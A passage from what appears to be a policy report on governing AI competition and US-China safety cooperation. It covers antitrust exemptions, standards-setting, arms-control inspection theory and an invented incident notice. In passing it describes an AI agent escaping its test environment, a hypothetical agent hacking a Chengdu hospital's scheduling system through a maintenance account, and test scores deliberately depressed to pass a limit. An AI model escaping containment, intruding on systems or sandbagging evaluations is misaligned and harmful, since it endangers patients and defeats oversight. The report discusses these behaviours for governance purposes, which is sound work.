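Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous or defective products and make no exception for AI. The current chair, Andrew Ferguson, warned in September that an antitrust exemption could shield established companies from competition: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

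Supporters of an exemption or safe harbour want more certainty than a friendly official can give. Suppose three developers delay their models by a month after informal encouragement from the Justice Department. A customer who claims to have lost money because of the delay could still sue, and private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses. The Mondaq note acknowledges that private lawsuits are a danger even if regulators are sympathetic.

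Kanter is probably right about most of the cooperation developers have tried so far, because sharing jailbreaks and admitting outside evaluators don't require anyone to produce less. His claim that companies can make safe products alone is also convincing for an ordinary defect, such as a missing safeguard that a developer can add before launch. It is much less convincing if the danger comes from the race itself, because then each company cuts its testing short for fear of falling behind. Supporters of an exemption have a better case for that problem, but they would also be asking Congress to let the industry's richest companies agree to compete less.

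Lawmakers could avoid the difficulty by setting the pace themselves. If a statute required every developer above some threshold to spend two months on outside testing, the companies would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement. They would also know that their American competitors faced the same delay. But Trump has rejected broad federal legislation on AI, so the companies are left to negotiate an agreement they may not be allowed to make.

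### Who writes the standards

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them", who may take part and whose interests the rules protect.

The plans for SAFA give him some reason for concern. The working group expected the first round of assessments to leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. If SAFA later decided that their models had become capable enough, they might have to meet standards that three of their competitors had written.

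Even a well-meant rule could put them at a disadvantage. Suppose SAFA required developers to monitor how customers use their models and to cut off anyone who attempts a cyberattack. Google can do this because its customers reach its models through Google's own systems. A developer that publishes its model for download can't, because it doesn't see how people use their copies. Even if SAFA's founders adopted the rule purely for safety, it would exclude a kind of product that competes with theirs.

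The founders can reply that the first standards would apply to them, so a small company with a modest model would have no compliance costs. Most of the danger comes from the most capable models, and the people who understand those models best work for the companies that build them. Getting the whole industry to agree might take years, since Meta's chief executive helped stop the federal version.

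That is a good answer to the complaint about costs, but not to Gomez's question about who decides, because a company can be free of a rule today and still need a say in what the rule will require once the company catches up. Open developers could have seats on the committee that sets the thresholds, and SAFA could accept other safeguards that work equally well. The Mondaq note advises companies to consider whom their cooperation might exclude and to adopt safeguards on membership and governance. SAFA's founders could submit its membership rules for a business review before launch, which would give Cohere and Meta a public document to object to.

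## Which safety information rivals can share without helping each other compete

Competition law leaves developers fairly free to exchange technical warnings, but a lawful warning can still help a competitor. A report on how an AI agent escaped its test environment may also show how good the agent is at hacking. Governments that exchange such reports risk helping an adversary's military as well as competing companies.

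### The risks in four kinds of safety research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered what could go wrong if countries such as the United States and China worked together on AI safety. They weighed four dangers:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help one country catch up with the other or overtake it.
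- It could expose other secrets. A joint study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, would require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
- It could give a participant an opening to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They then rated four areas of research against these dangers.

| | Makes AI more capable | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
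|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They are the best suited to sharing between rivals because the participants mostly write down what both already know, and neither needs access to the other's models. The main danger is that countries and companies sometimes push for standards that favour their own products.

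Verification researchers look for ways to check a claim someone has already made. An outsider who checks whether a model trained on one particular dataset learns only yes or no, while one who tries to discover what data it trained on may learn something valuable. Rivals can also agree in advance on what a check will reveal. For example, the Open Skies Treaty lets countries photograph each other's territory from aircraft, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution.

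A country could still build a backdoor into a jointly designed checking system and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

Evaluations, which measure what a model can do, are riskier to share because testers need techniques that draw out a model's best performance. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A tester who explains how she got a model's best performance may therefore also explain how to make the model more useful. Tests for weapons skills also contain specialist knowledge about weapons. Rivals could more safely compare tests for false or biased answers.

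Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing centre, is the least suitable form of cooperation between rivals because people can use the same computers for safety research or for building something dangerous.

These ratings are expert judgments. Bucknall and colleagues didn't run an exchange between rivals to see what leaked, and they don't claim that their list of risks or research areas is complete. They left the benefits of each area for later work, so although protocols were rated the least risky area, they may not be the most useful. An agreement that only records what both countries already do reveals no secrets, but it also has very little depth.

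The good rating for verification also applies mainly to research on methods. Two countries can safely work together to design a way of inspecting data centres and still refuse to let each other's inspectors in.

### What an inspector sees by accident

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to let inspectors go wherever they like because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also learn how to attack it. Most explanations of arms races rely on states' fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman found this fear an incomplete explanation because a state that wants to prove its honesty can allow such inspections.

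In their model, one state may secretly build a weapon while another watches it. In its simplest form, a deal to prevent this requires

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off a cheating state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is the weight on the next period. The left side is the most a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

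Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.2, S is 1, G is 4, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. The condition becomes 0.18 + 0.72τ ≥ 0.62, so monitoring must catch a secret effort at least 61 percent of the time.

Monitoring also has an upper limit. The more the watching state learns, the better it would do in a war, and at some point it would rather attack than keep the deal. If inspectors can reach 61 percent only by visiting sites where they would learn how their state could win that war, no deal is possible.

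In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

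Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, but limits on aircraft would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Better inspection methods can reduce how much sensitive information rivals reveal to each other. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time or place, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on more limited inspections. American officials had devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

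Coe and Vaynman explain why a deal that would benefit both sides may still fail. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that the two sides must first be open to a deal, which no inspection method can guarantee.

### Logs, test results and model access

Coe and Vaynman remark that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because a warship is large and looks nothing like a civilian ship. By that reasoning AI should be hard to limit, though they didn't write about it. Satellite images can show where a large data centre is, but not whether the computers inside are training a model to find new medicines or to break into banks.

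An agent's logs, the records of what it did, are often the best evidence of whether it attacked someone because it was told to or by accident. They may also contain its developer's instructions, customers' data and signs of what the developer's monitoring missed. If they include the model's reasoning, a competitor could train its own model on it.

Even a single test score can reveal a lot about a model. Suppose two countries agree not to release any model that scores above 50 on a test of hacking skill. A published score of 48 would show that the developer had complied and how close its model was to the limit. A trusted tester could instead report only that the model was within the limit. Both sides would then have to trust the test questions, and a developer that saw them beforehand could train its model to score low.

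Access to the model itself reveals the most, because a tester can keep asking new questions. Granting it weakens a developer's competitive position much less if the model is already on sale, like those that OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2025.

A device on AI chips could work like the missile sensor, reporting how much computing power a training run had used without revealing what the model had learned. Bucknall and colleagues describe proposals of this kind, but the technology is at an early stage and would have to resist physical tampering.

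Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. METR could conceivably do this for American companies, but it would be much harder to find an organisation that both the American and Chinese governments trusted.

### Why a general idea is easier to share

A country can also make its rival safer by giving it a safety device, which requires no inspections. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan over nuclear safety and security technology. An important example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

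The United States shared the basic design of these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. According to Bucknall and colleagues, both countries clearly gained from preventing an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. In the 1990s the United States also gave Russia much more involved help securing its nuclear material. But it did not share the locks with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan around 2001.

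Ding's explanation is that complex technologies are harder to pass on than general ideas. Once Soviet engineers knew that a bomb could have a coded lock, they could design their own. Later locks were more closely integrated with the weapon, so an American engineer who explained how to fit one might also have to discuss how the weapon worked. Engineers also learn much of this skill by working side by side, which requires trust between the two countries' specialists. American and Russian weapons scientists had built such trust, but contacts between American and Chinese weapons laboratories broke down in the late 1990s amid accusations of spying.

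Four cases are too few to separate the effect of trust among scientists from the effects of other differences between these countries. Causation may also run the other way, because governments that already want to cooperate are more likely to let their scientists meet.

The later history with China fits Ding's account fairly well. Between 2014 and 2020, Stanford University worked with Chinese nuclear experts on subjects such as protection against nuclear terrorism. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, say this work built on long relationships between scientists in the two countries. Rivalry has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. But experts from both countries still met in July 2026 at a centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened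 together ten years earlier (NTI, 2026). Such talks can keep specialists in touch, but they involve much less cooperation than installing equipment together.

AI safety measures also differ in how much access is needed to share them. A developer can tell a rival in one sentence to search its old records for break-ins by its own agents, but it would need far more access to help the rival build software that recognises such break-ins.

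### Topics for American and Chinese experts

A safe topic is useful only if both the United States and China care about it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in 44 documents from the two countries' governments and AI companies. They read each document line by line in its original language, sorted the passages by subject, and judged how far the two countries agreed.

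The study found at least moderate overlap on every major risk it tracked except privacy. Both countries' documents call for AI systems that work reliably and for telling users more about them. The study recommends starting talks with these areas of agreement.

The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, before President Trump returned to office and withdrew Biden's order on AI, one of the main American sources. About twice as many documents were Chinese as American. The researchers resolved disagreements by discussion and didn't formally measure how consistently they had sorted the passages. Two governments can also worry about the same thing without wanting to exchange information about it.

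Together, this study and the risk ratings suggest a few modest topics. Experts could compare methods for testing whether a medical chatbot gives reliable answers, or agree on what counts as an AI incident. Both topics matter to each country, and experts could discuss them without access to an advanced model.

The exchange of best practices for pre-release testing that Bessent expects is harder to classify. A rule that every developer should test for hacking skills before release is a protocol, and sharing it reveals almost nothing useful to a competitor. The test questions and the techniques for getting a model to perform at its best belong to evaluation, where sharing is riskier.

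Sharing even safety research can speed up a competitor. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It makes models safer but also improves their performance. Similarly, a method that makes an AI system follow orders reliably would prevent some accidents but also make the system more attractive to an army.

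RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that the United States may want to make its competitors safer in its own interest, as it did with the nuclear locks, but must avoid advancing China's AI capabilities. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management or incident reporting instead.

That seems right for unpublished techniques, especially those that make a model more obedient or draw out more of its abilities. It is less convincing for published methods. American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers. An official discussion of published work would add little to what Chinese developers can already learn.

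Avoiding all technical matters would also rule out joint research on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider fairly safe. The two countries would then have fewer ways to check any stronger agreement they wanted later.

### A notice about a hospital

Even incident reporting, which RAND considers one of the safer topics, requires decisions about technical detail. Bucknall and colleagues say that any reporting standard must specify what information goes to whom. The following example and its ratings were invented for this report and do not describe an actual or proposed form.

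Suppose an American developer discovers that one of its AI agents has hacked a hospital in Chengdu, China, and disrupted its surgery scheduling system. The developer tells Washington, which has to decide what to send Beijing over the planned incident channel.

| Possible field | Value to the receiver | Cost to the sender | In the first notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | High, because it narrows the search of the hospital's records | Low, though it may show how slowly the developer noticed | Yes |
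| Affected system | High, because staff know where to look | Low | Yes |
| Containment status | High, because it helps staff decide whether to disconnect the system | Low to moderate, since it may admit a loss of control | Yes, with "unknown" allowed |
| Contact | High, because staff will have questions | Very low | Yes |
| Model identity | Low at first, higher if other people in China can use the model | Moderate, since it may reveal an unreleased product | No, but say whether the public can use it |
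| Capability shown | High for how the agent got in, low for its general skill | Usually low for the way in, high for general skill | Only the way in |
| Full logs | Low in the first hours, high in a later investigation | Very high | No |

The cheap and useful fields mostly describe the hospital, whose staff could discover much of the same information themselves, given time. The expensive fields describe the model, and a minimum notice can leave nearly all of that out:

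> Between 18:40 and 20:15 UTC on 3 March, an AI agent operated from the United States had unauthorised access to the surgery scheduling server at the hospital named below. It entered through a remote maintenance account. Its operator stopped it at 20:15 but has not ruled out that it left something running. Disable the account and look for other accounts created after 18:40. The model behind the agent is not available to the public. A duty officer is on the number below at all hours.

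How the agent got in is the hardest field to get right. If the agent guessed a weak password, the United States loses nothing by sharing that. But if it discovered an unknown flaw in software that American hospitals also use, a full description would give Chinese government hackers a way into those hospitals until the software's maker fixed the flaw. Washington could name the service that the hospital should switch off, leave out how the attack worked, and alert the maker at the same time.

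The hospital can check most of the notice against its own records. If it finds a login to the maintenance account at 18:40, it has good evidence that the warning is real, and no Chinese official has to see anything inside the American company. The naval treaties between the world wars worked similarly, because each country could check the others' warships without inspections.

But the hospital's records can't show whether the break-in was an accident. The developer's logs might, but sharing them would help a rival more than sharing anything else in the table. A third party could read the logs and tell both governments only whether anyone had instructed the agent to attack the hospital. China would have to trust that the logs were complete, and the United States would have to trust the third party not to pass on anything else. Governments have good reason to hesitate, because the CIA infiltrated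 the inspection teams in Iraq.
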